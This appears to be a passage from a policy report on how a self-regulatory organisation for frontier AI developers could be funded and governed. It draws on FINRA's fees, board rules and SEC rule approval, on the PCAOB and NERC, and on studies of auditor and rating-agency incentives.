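A hypothetical brokerage has revenue of $60 million, 200 registered people and ten branch offices, and sells 500 million shares spread evenly over the year. At the 2026 rates in FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*, with no trading fee in the last quarter, it would owe about $291,000.

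| Charge | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income assessment | $1,200 on the first $1 million, 0.1827% of the next $24 million, 0.3909% of the next $25 million, 0.0779% of the last $10 million | $150,563 |
| Trading activity fee | 375 million shares × $0.000195 | $73,125 |
| Personnel assessment | 5 × $245, 20 × $235 and 175 × $225 | $45,300 |
| Branch offices | 10 × ($245 registration + $75 processing) | $3,200 |
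| Registration system and continuing education | 200 × ($70 + $25) | $19,000 |
| Total | | $291,188 |

This estimate assumes that no single trade is large enough to reach the cap on the trading fee, that nobody registers with more than five regulators, and that the averaging rule doesn't raise the bill. It leaves out occasional charges, such as exams for new recruits. The total is about 0.5% of the firm's revenue.

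If the firm's revenue drops to $30 million after two years of gross income assessments at $150,563, the formula alone would give $64,593. Under the averaging rule, the firm instead pays (150,563 + 150,563 + 64,593) ÷ 3, or about $121,900. This helps keep FINRA's funding stable but is hard on a firm in trouble. In an AI SRO, the same rule would fall hardest on a developer that had just lost customers to a rival.

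Big firms also pay a smaller percentage of their revenue. A brokerage with revenue of $5 billion would owe a gross income assessment of about $2.9 million, or 0.06% of revenue, compared with 0.25% for the firm in the table. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* gives member firms' combined revenue in 2025 as $776.8 billion. The $991 million that FINRA collected in regulatory levies, after rebates, was about 0.13% of that total.

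### Limits on fees and fines

Section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act requires FINRA to charge reasonable fees and allocate them equitably among its members. The statute doesn't define "reasonable" or "equitable", or set a maximum fee. In practice the control is procedural. FINRA's board approves a change, FINRA files it with the SEC, and the SEC publishes it for comment. Like FINRA's minor rule changes, a fee change can take effect on filing, as the trading fee holiday did.

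Larger fee changes can take longer. FINRA (2024) said that its board unanimously approved a multi-year plan of fee increases before FINRA filed it. The SEC approved the plan in January 2025, and the main increases began in 2026. In September 2026 FINRA filed to postpone the remaining increases by two years, a delay that Gayed reports would save firms about $718 million.

This procedure protects firms from excessive fees better than it protects the public from an underfunded FINRA. The SEC can examine FINRA's budget, but FINRA's board approves it. Public governors outnumber industry governors on that board, although Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority.

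Fines create a different problem, since a regulator that keeps them has a reason to impose them. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It may spend fines on one-off investments in better oversight or compliance, on education and training, on investments needed to meet new legal or audit requirements, and on topping up depleted reserves. It assumes no fines in its operating budget and doesn't tie staff pay to them.

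These restrictions are FINRA's own policy, and they constrain it less than they seem to. FINRA spent $84.9 million on permitted purposes in 2025. Fines covered all but $10.7 million of that, which came from reserves and surplus income. If FINRA had imposed another $10 million in fines, it would have kept $10 million more of its other money. The temptation to fine firms for revenue is probably weak at FINRA, where fines are a small part of total income. But in an AI SRO, a single fine large enough to matter to a leading developer could exceed the SRO's annual budget. It would be safer for Congress to send an AI SRO's fines to the Treasury.

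### Charging someone other than the inspected firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The public companies, which the PCAOB does not inspect, pay most of its costs in proportion to their market value, and broker-dealers pay a smaller share. The audit firms pay only modest registration and annual fees, so they can't threaten to cut off most of its funding after a harsh inspection. The PCAOB's fines don't add to its budget either, because by law they go to scholarships for accounting students.

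The public companies that fund the PCAOB have a stake in how strict it is, because they hire the auditors and pay more when the PCAOB demands more thorough audits. Congress therefore gave the SEC the power to approve the PCAOB's annual budget, which takes the decision away from the industry but exposes it to politics. For 2026 the SEC approved $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the self-regulatory organisation for the electricity grid, spreads its costs over nearly everyone who uses power by charging the utilities that deliver it in proportion to how much their customers consume. The utilities pass the charge on in their bills. The owners of power plants and transmission lines must also follow NERC's rules, but its income doesn't depend on how much they pay. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises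 NERC, approves its budget.

With the cost spread this widely, no payer has much leverage over NERC. Hardly any payer has a reason to watch how the money is spent, either, because the charge on a household bill is too small to notice. The firms that NERC regulates still follow its budget closely because they are subject to the inspections it funds.

### What happens when the client stops choosing

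Evidence on whether payment changes an assessor's findings comes from other industries, and the best of it is from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. The state requires many polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Under the normal system, a plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it directly. An auditor who reported that a plant was breaking pollution limits could expect the plant to hire someone else next time.

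*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 plants at random, randomly assigned auditors to them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the researchers also paid auditors according to their accuracy. The other 240 plants kept the normal system.

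Audits under the normal system were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants studied, about 29% of readings in the comparison group falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

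The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the normal system, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs. More honest reports reduced pollution because the state regulator could punish extreme violations once it knew about them. Honest reports on AI models would need a similar threat of punishment behind them to have a similar effect.

Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully for the plants the researchers assigned to them than for the plants that had hired them, so the improvement came from the rules they worked under, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers changed assignment, payment and re-checking together, so the experiment can't show the effect of payment alone. An SRO that collected a levy but let developers pick their testers would be relying on one of these changes with no evidence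 from this experiment that it works without the others.

A study of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard and Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had already made the same change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, using Moody's ratings as the benchmark because Moody's charged issuers throughout that period.

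When investors paid Standard and Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greater. If Standard and Poor's had changed how it judged all bonds, its other ratings would probably have risen too.

The comparison doesn't establish whether the earlier ratings were too harsh or the later ones too generous, since Moody's ratings might have been inflated too. It is also weak evidence about a compulsory levy. When Standard and Poor's began charging issuers, each issuer became a client whose future business it could lose. An AI SRO's members would pay regardless of their test results, so the incentive that probably raised the ratings would be much weaker.

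Neither study covers an assessor whose total budget depends on the people it assesses. In Gujarat, the researchers set the fee in advance, so the plants had no say over the size of the pool. The experiment supports taking the choice of tester away from each developer, but it can't show that developers would fund the testing properly.

The re-checks would transfer well to AI, perhaps better than anything else in the experiment, because a second team can test exactly the same version of a model. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a second reading may differ even if the first was accurate. If the second team finds a dangerous ability in a model that the first team missed, the SRO learns that the first test was not thorough enough. Random assignment would be harder, because few people have both the skill and the security clearance to test for biological weapons, and many of them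 will have worked for one of the developers.

### How AI evaluators are paid now

The non-profit METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from developers for its evaluations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large philanthropic donors. But METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, and it can't test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could cut off that access, even though it doesn't pay METR.

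By contrast, contractors that attack models get both access and payment from the developer. This may work well when a company wants to find its own model's faults before hackers do, but it gives the public little reassurance.

Taxpayers fund the government testers. Britain has given its AI Security Institute about £66 million a year. American funding has been much smaller. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the body that later became CAISI, which would have paid for ten good engineers at Thomas's rate of $1 million each, leaving nothing for computing.

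Hassabis wants "substantial" funding for his standards body, mostly from industry, to attract leading specialists and pay for large-scale testing. He doesn't say who would provide the rest or how companies would split their share. Taxpayers might cover part of the cost, since he wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to help with tests that bear on national security.

Thomas would collect the levy from compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power AI models run on, and let them pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would cover foreign and open-weight models run on American infrastructure, even if their developers never joined the SRO. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a percentage of spending on compute. The SRO would propose its budget within those limits, and the supervisor would have to approve it.

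This resembles the grid levy, and Thomas argues that it would dilute the influence of any one developer. The dilution may be smaller than it looks, because some of the companies paying the levy would have the same interests as the SRO's members. Google develops frontier models and rents out computing power, while Microsoft and Amazon have large investments in other developers.

The levy would also have to cover computing that a company supplies to itself. Otherwise Google or Meta could train a model in its own data centres without paying, while a smaller rival that rents its computers would pay in full. Congress would also need to decide what counts as AI computing, because cloud companies also host payroll systems and video streaming. A levy on specialised AI chips would be easier to administer than one on all cloud services, but neither would cover data centres abroad.

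### An example budget

None of the proposals gives a total budget, but a rough estimate is $400 million a year. This assumes that the SRO employs 200 technical specialists at $1 million each and 150 inspectors, lawyers and administrators at $300,000 each. It also assumes that the SRO tests 20 major models or versions a year, with $5 million of computing for each, and spends another $55 million on secure buildings, outside testers and re-checks.

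| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists | 200 × $1 million | $200 million |
| Other staff | 150 × $300,000 | $45 million |
| Computing for tests | 20 × $5 million | $100 million |
| Security, outside testers and re-checks | Fixed sum | $55 million |
| Total | | $400 million |

FINRA spent $1,138 million on pay and benefits in 2025, including the cost of a large buyout programme, while its workforce fell from about 4,200 to 3,700. That is roughly $290,000 per employee, so the $300,000 figure for ordinary staff is realistic. The AI SRO's specialists, however, would cost more than three times as much as FINRA's average employee.

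This budget would equal 0.1% of the largest technology companies' capital spending, assuming they together spend $400 billion a year on data centres and other capital projects, a cautious round figure for 2026. FINRA's members pay a similar percentage in regulatory levies, 0.13%, but of revenue rather than capital spending. Computing for the tests is the least certain cost. If thorough testing raised it tenfold, the total budget would be $1.3 billion, still only about 0.3% of capital spending.

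The industry can afford an AI SRO, but dividing the $400 million bill is harder. If five members shared it equally, each would pay $80 million, which might be too much for a newcomer with one product. A levy in proportion to revenue would be fairer to the newcomer but would make the SRO dependent on its largest member. A company with 45% of the members' revenue, for example, would provide $180 million.

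If that company refused to pay during a dispute, the SRO might have to stop testing while the supervisor or a court enforced the debt. FINRA would lose little revenue if one typical member stopped paying, and it aims to keep at least a year's spending in reserve. An AI SRO could build a reserve of one year's spending by adding 20% to its levy for five years. Until then, it would need a government loan or an initial contribution that members couldn't take back.

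Thomas's minimum and maximum would help, but a minimum set only as a percentage of compute spending would shrink when spending fell. Suppose Congress set it at 0.05%. With annual spending of $400 billion, the SRO would be sure of $200 million. If the AI market crashed and spending fell by three quarters, the minimum would drop to $50 million, while the models already in use would be just as dangerous as before. A minimum in dollars that rises with inflation would protect the SRO better in a slump, and the percentage could still apply when spending grew.

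### The members' power over the total

A compulsory levy removes the power that the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors. A developer that fails a test can't hire a more lenient SRO, and it owes the same amount whether its model passes or fails. But the members still share an interest in how much testing the SRO can afford. They can pursue it through the board, if the board sets the budget, or by lobbying the supervisor and Congress.

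FINRA has returned surplus funds to the industry, refunding members $50 million of its 2024 fees in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026. The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026) explains that the second rebate covered each eligible firm's $1,200 minimum fee, and the rest was distributed in proportion to the firm's other regulatory fees. The trading fee holiday and the filing to postpone the increases followed six months later. FINRA was also cutting its staff over this period.

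The law firm Meyer Wilson Werning (2026), which represents defrauded investors, objected that nearly 30% of investors who win arbitration awards at FINRA never receive the money, and wanted the $100 million to go to those investors. The firm has an interest in getting its clients paid, but the objection is reasonable. FINRA could also have spent the surplus on more inspections.

The rebates don't prove that the members captured the budget, because FINRA's reserve was well above its target of one year's spending, heavy trading had produced unplanned income, and a non-profit has good reason to return money it doesn't need. But the rebates do show that someone has to decide how much a regulator needs, and that the firms paying for it will usually benefit from a low figure. Outsiders would find it even harder to judge the right amount for an AI SRO, because nobody yet knows how much testing is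 enough.

With five members, this problem would be worse than at FINRA. A typical broker-dealer saves so little from a budget cut that it has hardly any reason to lobby for one. The levy would also be a minor expense for a frontier developer, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $80 million in about a day and a half. But the developer would care much more about what the money buys, because more specialists might find a fault that delays its next model, or might finish the tests sooner.

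Whether developers want a well-funded SRO depends on what happens when it runs late. If a model must stay off the market until testing is finished, developers will want an SRO with enough staff to work quickly. Partly for this reason, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in return the agency commits to target dates for its reviews. But if developers may release a model automatically after 30 days, they benefit from an understaffed SRO, which will run out of time before it finds much. Deadlines that protect start-ups from long delays could therefore give every member a reason to keep the budget small. Allowing an extension when testers find signs of danger would weaken that incentive.

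The supervisor could counter the members' influence if it had the power to raise the SRO's budget as well as cut it. It would also need its own estimate of testing costs, since an agency that relied on the members' figures could only approve what they proposed. But the PCAOB's experience suggests that the supervisor may itself want the SRO to have a smaller budget. A minimum set in statute is harder to lower, because the president and the agency can't change it without Congress.

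*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, proposes that any compulsory AI SRO expire after five years unless Congress votes to keep it. Even a statutory minimum would then need renewing. Congress could use the vote to end a wasteful or captured SRO, but the SRO's members could also use the deadline to lobby for a smaller levy. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the levy continue at its existing rate until it had voted on a new one.

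## The governing board and the risk of capture

FINRA's board approves its budget, rules and fees, so member firms that controlled the board would control all three. According to FINRA, the board had 22 seats in August 2026. Eleven were for public governors, who must have no material business relationship with a broker-dealer. Ten were for industry governors, who come from the firms, and one was for the chief executive.

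FINRA describes its 22-seat board as having a public majority, but public governors hold eleven seats, which is exactly half. If they disagree with the industry governors, the chief executive's vote decides. The public governors' lead has also shrunk. Stoltmann and Edwards's *FINRA Governance Review* counted 13 of them in 2017, and there were 12 in 2024, while the industry kept ten seats throughout.

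Member firms elect only seven of the 22 governors. Small firms choose three, mid-size firms one and large firms three. A committee of the board nominates candidates for these seats, and others can get on the ballot with petitions from 3% of the firms in their size class. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), that meant five large firms or 86 small ones. The committee nominated Scott Curtis, an executive at the brokerage Raymond James, for the large-firm seat and nobody for the small-firm seat. FINRA reported that the firms re-elected Curtis and that the board again chose him as chair.

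The board appoints the public governors and the other three industry governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* require the nominating committee to have at least as many public governors as industry governors and bar the chief executive from joining it. Investors have no vote in choosing governors. When FINRA began in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator wanted groups such as the Consumer Federation of America to help choose the public governors, but the board kept that power.

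The by-laws also require public governors to outnumber industry governors, but federal law does not. Section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act (*15 USC 78o-3*) guarantees members "a fair representation" in choosing directors and running the association. It requires only that at least one director come from outside the member firms to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. The SEC could therefore grant FINRA's reported request for an industry majority without an Act of Congress.

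Absences among public governors can also give industry governors a majority. A board meeting needs more than half of all governors and at least half of the public ones, and nobody may vote by proxy. If six public governors and all ten industry governors attend, the industry governors can win any ordinary vote.

### Who counts as independent

Under the by-laws, a governor counts as an industry governor if, within the past year, he or she was an employee, officer, controlling owner or non-independent director of a broker-dealer, or worked for an SRO. Someone who left a brokerage thirteen months ago can become a public governor if there is no remaining "material business relationship", a term the by-laws don't define.

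In August 2026 the public governors included a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. They also included two former heads of the SEC's trading division, a former chair of Ontario's securities regulator and the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund.

Stoltmann, who led an association of lawyers for investors, and Edwards, a law professor, objected that several public governors had long industry careers. Their main example was William Heyman, who chaired FINRA from a public seat in 2017. He had joined the NASD's board as an industry governor, and the NASD reclassified him as public in 2006 although he still worked for the same insurer, Travelers. He had earlier held senior posts at Smith Barney, Salomon Brothers and Citigroup.

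A governor who has had a career in the industry won't necessarily vote with it, and a board needs people who understand the business. But FINRA's test mainly covers present ties, so it can't distinguish a former executive who is ready to challenge old colleagues from one who still shares their views.

### The Nasdaq odd-eighths case

Public governors have outnumbered industry governors since a scandal in the 1990s. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers called market makers posted two prices for each stock, a bid at which they would buy and a higher ask at which they would sell. Ordinary investors generally bought at the lowest ask and sold at the highest bid. The difference between the two, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors and a source of profit for dealers.

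Prices for most Nasdaq stocks moved in eighths of a dollar. Suppose the best bid for a stock was $20.50 and the best ask was $20.75. Any dealer could halve the spread by bidding $20.625 (20 and five eighths). An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose $125 instead of $250. But if dealers avoided odd eighths (one, three, five or seven), the spread could not fall below 25 cents.

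Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, compared quotes for 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks with quotes for similar stocks on the New York and American stock exchanges. Traders on the exchanges used the full range of eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq, odd eighths were almost absent for 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple. The professors tested innocent explanations, such as a preference for round prices that make bargaining quicker, but none accounted for the pattern. They asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding, with each keeping spreads wide because the others did.

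Newspapers reported these findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. Nearly all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed together. The cost of dealing in these stocks is unlikely to have halved overnight, so the old spreads had probably included profits that competition should have removed.

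Some economists doubted that collusion explained the missing odd-eighth quotes. Brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer, who only had to match the best price on the screen, so a dealer who improved that price might gain little business. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, by Paul Godek, argues that this practice explains the missing quotes. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) examines stocks that moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges. Spreads fell immediately for stocks that had lacked odd-eighth quotes, but not for the rest. This supports the collusion explanation, though Barclay consulted for investors who were suing the dealers.

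The SEC had evidence that the academics lacked. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines, took testimony from dealers and NASD officials, and analysed over a year of quotes. By convention, a dealer whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to quote only in even eighths. Before May 1994, quotes for more than 80% of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier followed the convention. Traders called it an "ethic" or a "professional norm", and some harassed or refused to trade with dealers who broke it. The SEC, like the Justice Department, found no express agreement among all the dealers, but concluded that the convention often raised investors' costs.

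The NASD knew of evidence for the convention by 1990 but failed to investigate it properly. It was also lax in enforcing rules that required dealers to honour their posted prices and report trades on time. Its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board, and committees made up mostly of members handled nearly all disciplinary cases. A review led by the former senator Warren Rudman found that the board was poorly suited to overseeing Nasdaq. The NASD's Trading Committee, which mainly represented market makers, had taken on that role and drafted rules for the market in which its own members dealt. Some firms alleged that the NASD had singled them out for discipline because the dominant market makers disliked how they traded.

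The NASD adopted most of Rudman's recommendations. By 1996 people from outside the industry held a majority of seats on its board. The NASD put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries, whose boards had equal numbers of members from inside and outside the industry. On 8 August the SEC (1996) announced that it had censured the NASD, which consented without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD also committed an extra $100 million over five years to surveillance, inspections and enforcement.

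Academics and journalists exposed the convention, which neither the Nasdaq board nor the NASD's had done. They could do so because researchers had access to the price data. An AI SRO might keep the equivalent data secret. Google wants auditors to submit their final reports to the SRO confidentially, partly because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) calls for published summaries, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets. Outsiders could check these summaries, but they would have much less to work with than Christie and Schultz had in the price data.

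### How capture works

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that costs each customer a little may be worth a great deal to a few firms, so the firms have a much stronger reason to organise. An extra 12.5 cents a share mattered little to most Nasdaq investors, but a dealer earned it on a huge number of shares. The people an unsafe AI model might harm would be even harder to organise, because they don't know they will be harmed until it happens.

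Firms can capture an SRO by outvoting everyone else on its board, as members could at the NASD. A majority of public governors prevents this if they attend, vote together when it matters and are independent in practice.

A public majority on the board does much less to prevent capture through staff careers. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to antagonise it, whoever sits on the board. People who have spent years in an industry may also share its view of which risks are acceptable, even if they want nothing from it. Gondwe would limit moves between the SRO and the companies it oversees. But a strict limit would put off some of the few people who can do the job, especially if it kept them out of the industry for several years afterwards.

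A board also relies on others for information. Thomas proposes that full-time staff report to the board and that employees on loan from developers help the technical committees draft rules. This somewhat resembles the NASD's Trading Committee, but his plan is safer because the board would have an independent majority and enforcement staff would be separate from the people who design the tests. Still, if only the employees on loan understood how a new training method worked, the board might have to take their word for it.

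Thomas would also create a committee of safety officers from all the developers, who could report emerging risks directly to the board. The board would then hear from people other than chief executives and lobbyists, although the officers' employers would still pay their salaries. Thomas suggests that the SRO license those who approve important tests. An officer who could take the licence to another company would find it easier to refuse to approve a bad test.

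Control of the agenda is another form of influence, because governors can't vote for a rule that never reaches them. At FINRA, the chair and the chief executive can put items on the agenda, and the chair is an industry governor. A clear public majority on the board could prevent this kind of capture, but only if the public governors used their power to choose the chair and decide who sits on the committees.

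### Proposed boards for an AI SRO

Thomas's design is the most detailed of the 2026 proposals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and all governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Only the board could remove a governor, which would protect the board from the president.

Member developers would elect the industry governors as a group, instead of each appointing its own. Thomas thinks this would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favour it. But electing governors makes little difference when five developers fill five seats, unless some developers form an alliance. If they filled each seat by a separate majority vote, three allied developers could choose all five governors. An AI SRO would therefore need a duty of fair representation like FINRA's. Thomas accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat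 at first.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate for each independent seat. The candidate would then need support from majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Because there would be no sitting governors at the start, Congress would have to name the first independent governors itself or set up a committee to select them.

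Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but his approval rule would let the industry reject people it expects to be strict. With five industry governors, any three could block a candidate. If they blocked replacements for three of the eight public governors, the board would have five governors from each group. FINRA's appointed governors can stay until a successor takes over. A similar rule would help when a term expired, but not when a governor resigned or died. Congress could let the supervisor fill any seat that stayed empty for six months, though that would give a politically motivated supervisor a reason to veto candidates until it could fill the seat itself.

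Google proposes a board of independent directors and industry representatives but does not say how many of each. It wants the board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe wants a majority of governors to represent the public interest, and worries that Google's wording would make a cautious governor look like a threat to American competitiveness. Even with a public majority, that wording could give developers grounds to challenge a decision to delay a model.

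Hassabis wants technical experts and members from the open-source community on the board. An open-source governor could warn the others when a rule would make it impossible to publish a model's weights. But the seat might go to an employee of a company that publishes open-weight models, who would have as much at stake as any other industry governor. Thomas also doubts that governors need to be winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, because in his plan the staff would write the rules and run the tests. Governors would need to understand AI, but mainly they would need good judgement and the confidence to challenge powerful companies.

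### Votes on a board of 13

A board with eight public and five industry governors fits Thomas's design. Suppose it votes on a rule that would make every developer wait longer before releasing a model, and the rule passes only if more governors vote for it than against it.

| Situation | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public governors in favour, all industry governors opposed | 8 | 5 | Passes |
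| One public governor joins the industry | 7 | 6 | Passes |
| Two public governors join the industry | 6 | 7 | Fails |
| Two public governors join the industry, but one industry governor supports the rule | 7 | 6 | Passes |
| Three public governors abstain because of conflicts of interest | 5 | 5 | Fails |
| Four public governors are absent | 4 | 5 | Fails |

The public governors would keep their majority if one of them voted with the industry governors, but not if two did. On a smaller board with seven public and five industry governors, one defection would produce a tie. A lead of three is therefore much safer than a lead of two, although Thomas would accept either.

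The industry governors may split over a rule that burdens one developer, but they are more likely to vote together on longer testing or a bigger budget, which would burden them all. In those votes, the independence of two or three public governors could decide the result.

Removing a compromised governor would be difficult. FINRA requires two thirds of the governors in office to vote for removal, which would mean nine votes on a board of 13. Even if all eight public governors voted to remove an industry governor, they would need at least one industry vote.

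### Experts with ties to developers

FINRA can recruit public governors from universities, pension funds and the many retired regulators and executives. An AI SRO would have far fewer candidates. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that the people who can test frontier models properly increasingly work in private companies. Many academics also depend on developers for research grants, computing credits or jobs for their students.

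Former employees may still own shares in a developer. Suppose a governor left a developer two years ago with shares worth $3 million. If a vote to delay the developer's next model cut the company's value by 5%, the governor would lose $150,000. FINRA's one-year rule would not disqualify the governor, who left more than a year ago and owns too little of the company to control it. The shares would be disqualifying only if the SRO treated them as a material business relationship.

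The SRO could require candidates to sell their shares in a former employer before they join the board, and ask developers to agree in advance to buy back the shares at an independently assessed price. The agreement would help because shares in a private company can be hard to sell without its permission. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, doesn't help much if the governor knows that the trust still holds the shares. A governor could abstain from votes about the former employer, but three abstentions could defeat a rule on a 13-seat board.

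A ban on all financial interests would be too broad. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia make up a large part of common stock-market funds, so nearly anyone with a pension has some money in AI. The SRO could exempt broad funds while banning direct holdings in developers and their main suppliers. The ban would also need to cover spouses.

Conflicts can also appear after a governor takes office. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which the changing interests of public governors gradually move a board away from the public's priorities. A governor might join a cloud company's board or start advising an investment fund. FINRA can end a governor's term if the person no longer fits the seat and staying would break the rules on the board's composition. An AI SRO would also need annual checks, because governors may not volunteer information that would end their terms.

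### Shared investors and suppliers

Thomas expects developers to support enforcement against their rivals, but some of them own part of a rival. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic. Suppose one developer owns 14% of another, and a strict ruling would reduce the second company's value by $1 billion while bringing the first $120 million in extra business. The first would lose $140 million on its stake, so it would be better off if the SRO did nothing.

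Companies linked in this way might vote together in board elections even though they appear to be competitors. FINRA's by-laws presume that an owner controls a company once it holds 20% of the voting shares, so a 14% stake would not trigger the presumption. An AI SRO could use a lower threshold, perhaps 5%, and stop linked companies from holding more than one industry seat between them. Thomas relies on independent governors to outvote such blocs. This would work for ordinary decisions, but under his approval rule a bloc could still veto new independent governors.

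Suppliers cause a different problem. A company that sells chips or cloud services to several developers may not care which of them wins, but it earns more when all of them train and release models quickly. If the independence test covered only ties to developers, an executive from such a supplier could take a public seat. Stoltmann and Edwards describe a similar weakness at FINRA, whose test seems to allow public seats to go to people from companies that rely on brokers to sell their financial products. An AI SRO should classify major suppliers and investors as industry, even though this would shrink the pool of candidates further.

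### Whether other regulators would do better

Some opponents would reject an SRO however carefully Congress designed its board. In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer summarises their view that SROs are opaque private bodies with powers that belong to government. He thinks an AI SRO could still work if federal officials reviewed its important decisions thoroughly. Before she became an SEC commissioner, Hester Peirce criticised FINRA for its "troubling independence from government, industry, and the public". A public majority on the board reduces the firms' influence but does not answer her criticism, because the public still can't vote the governors out.

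The supervisor is supposed to provide that accountability, but its oversight may be weak. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 report by Congress's auditors, who found that the SEC had conducted little or no oversight of FINRA's governance. The SEC had checked whether the board had the right mix of members, but not how governors handled conflicts of interest. In its Nasdaq report, the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing the sort of misconduct it had found.

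Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want a separate organisation that takes no money from AI companies, rather than the SRO, to define what counts as safe and properly tested. A captured board would then find it harder to lower the standard, though it could still apply it leniently. The new organisation would face the same shortage of independent experts.

Thomas replies that every form of regulation can be captured. A government agency would also need information from developers, and its staff could also leave to work for them. He compares the SRO with the informal negotiations over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026. No public governors had a vote in those talks, or in the private conversations with Trump that reportedly stalled the draft order.

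This is a strong argument against leaving things as they were in 2026, but a weaker one against a properly funded agency. Federal agencies must follow open-records and conflict-of-interest laws that don't automatically apply to a private SRO. The SEC bars its employees from working for any company it regulates, and Stoltmann and Edwards say its rules would forbid some of the outside posts that FINRA's public governors held. Congress could apply similar rules to an AI SRO and make it publish each governor's financial interests, votes and abstentions. Developers could still lobby the White House after losing a vote, but the public would know how the board had voted before any official overruled it.

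## Writing the rules under government supervision, and the constitutional limits

A rule passed by FINRA's board becomes binding only if the SEC approves it. FINRA must file the text with the SEC, which publishes it and collects comments before deciding. The rule that lets FINRA label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" went through this whole process.

### One rule's route through FINRA and the SEC

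FINRA's staff usually write the first draft of a rule and discuss it with advisory committees, many of whose members work for brokerages. In May 2019 FINRA published a draft of the restricted-firm rule and asked for comments. Every year, FINRA would count the disciplinary cases, customer awards and similar events on the records of each firm and its brokers, and compare the totals with thresholds for firms of that size. A firm above the thresholds might have to put money into an account that it could not draw on without permission. After its board authorised the filing, FINRA submitted the rule to the SEC in November 2020.

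Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act governs the rest of the process. Its deadlines run from the day the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. This rule's proposal appeared there on 4 December 2020.

| Days after publication | What the SEC must do by then |
|---|---|
| 45 | Approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings |
| 90 | Take that step, if it extended the first deadline |
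| 180 | Decide, if it opened proceedings |
| 240 | Decide, if it extended the proceedings |

If the SEC misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Here the SEC used nearly all the time it had. It opened proceedings in March 2021, FINRA revised parts of the proposal, and the SEC approved it on 30 July, 238 days after the proposal was published. The rule took effect in January 2022, 32 months after FINRA published the draft.

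At this stage the SEC cannot edit a proposed rule and must approve it if it is consistent with the Act. In practice, SEC staff tell FINRA their concerns, and FINRA files an amendment.

Minor changes avoid this wait because they take effect on filing. They include new fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative changes. Other changes also qualify if they don't significantly affect investors or competition, but they usually can't be applied until 30 days after filing. If the SEC suspends a change within 60 days of filing, the change goes through the full process.

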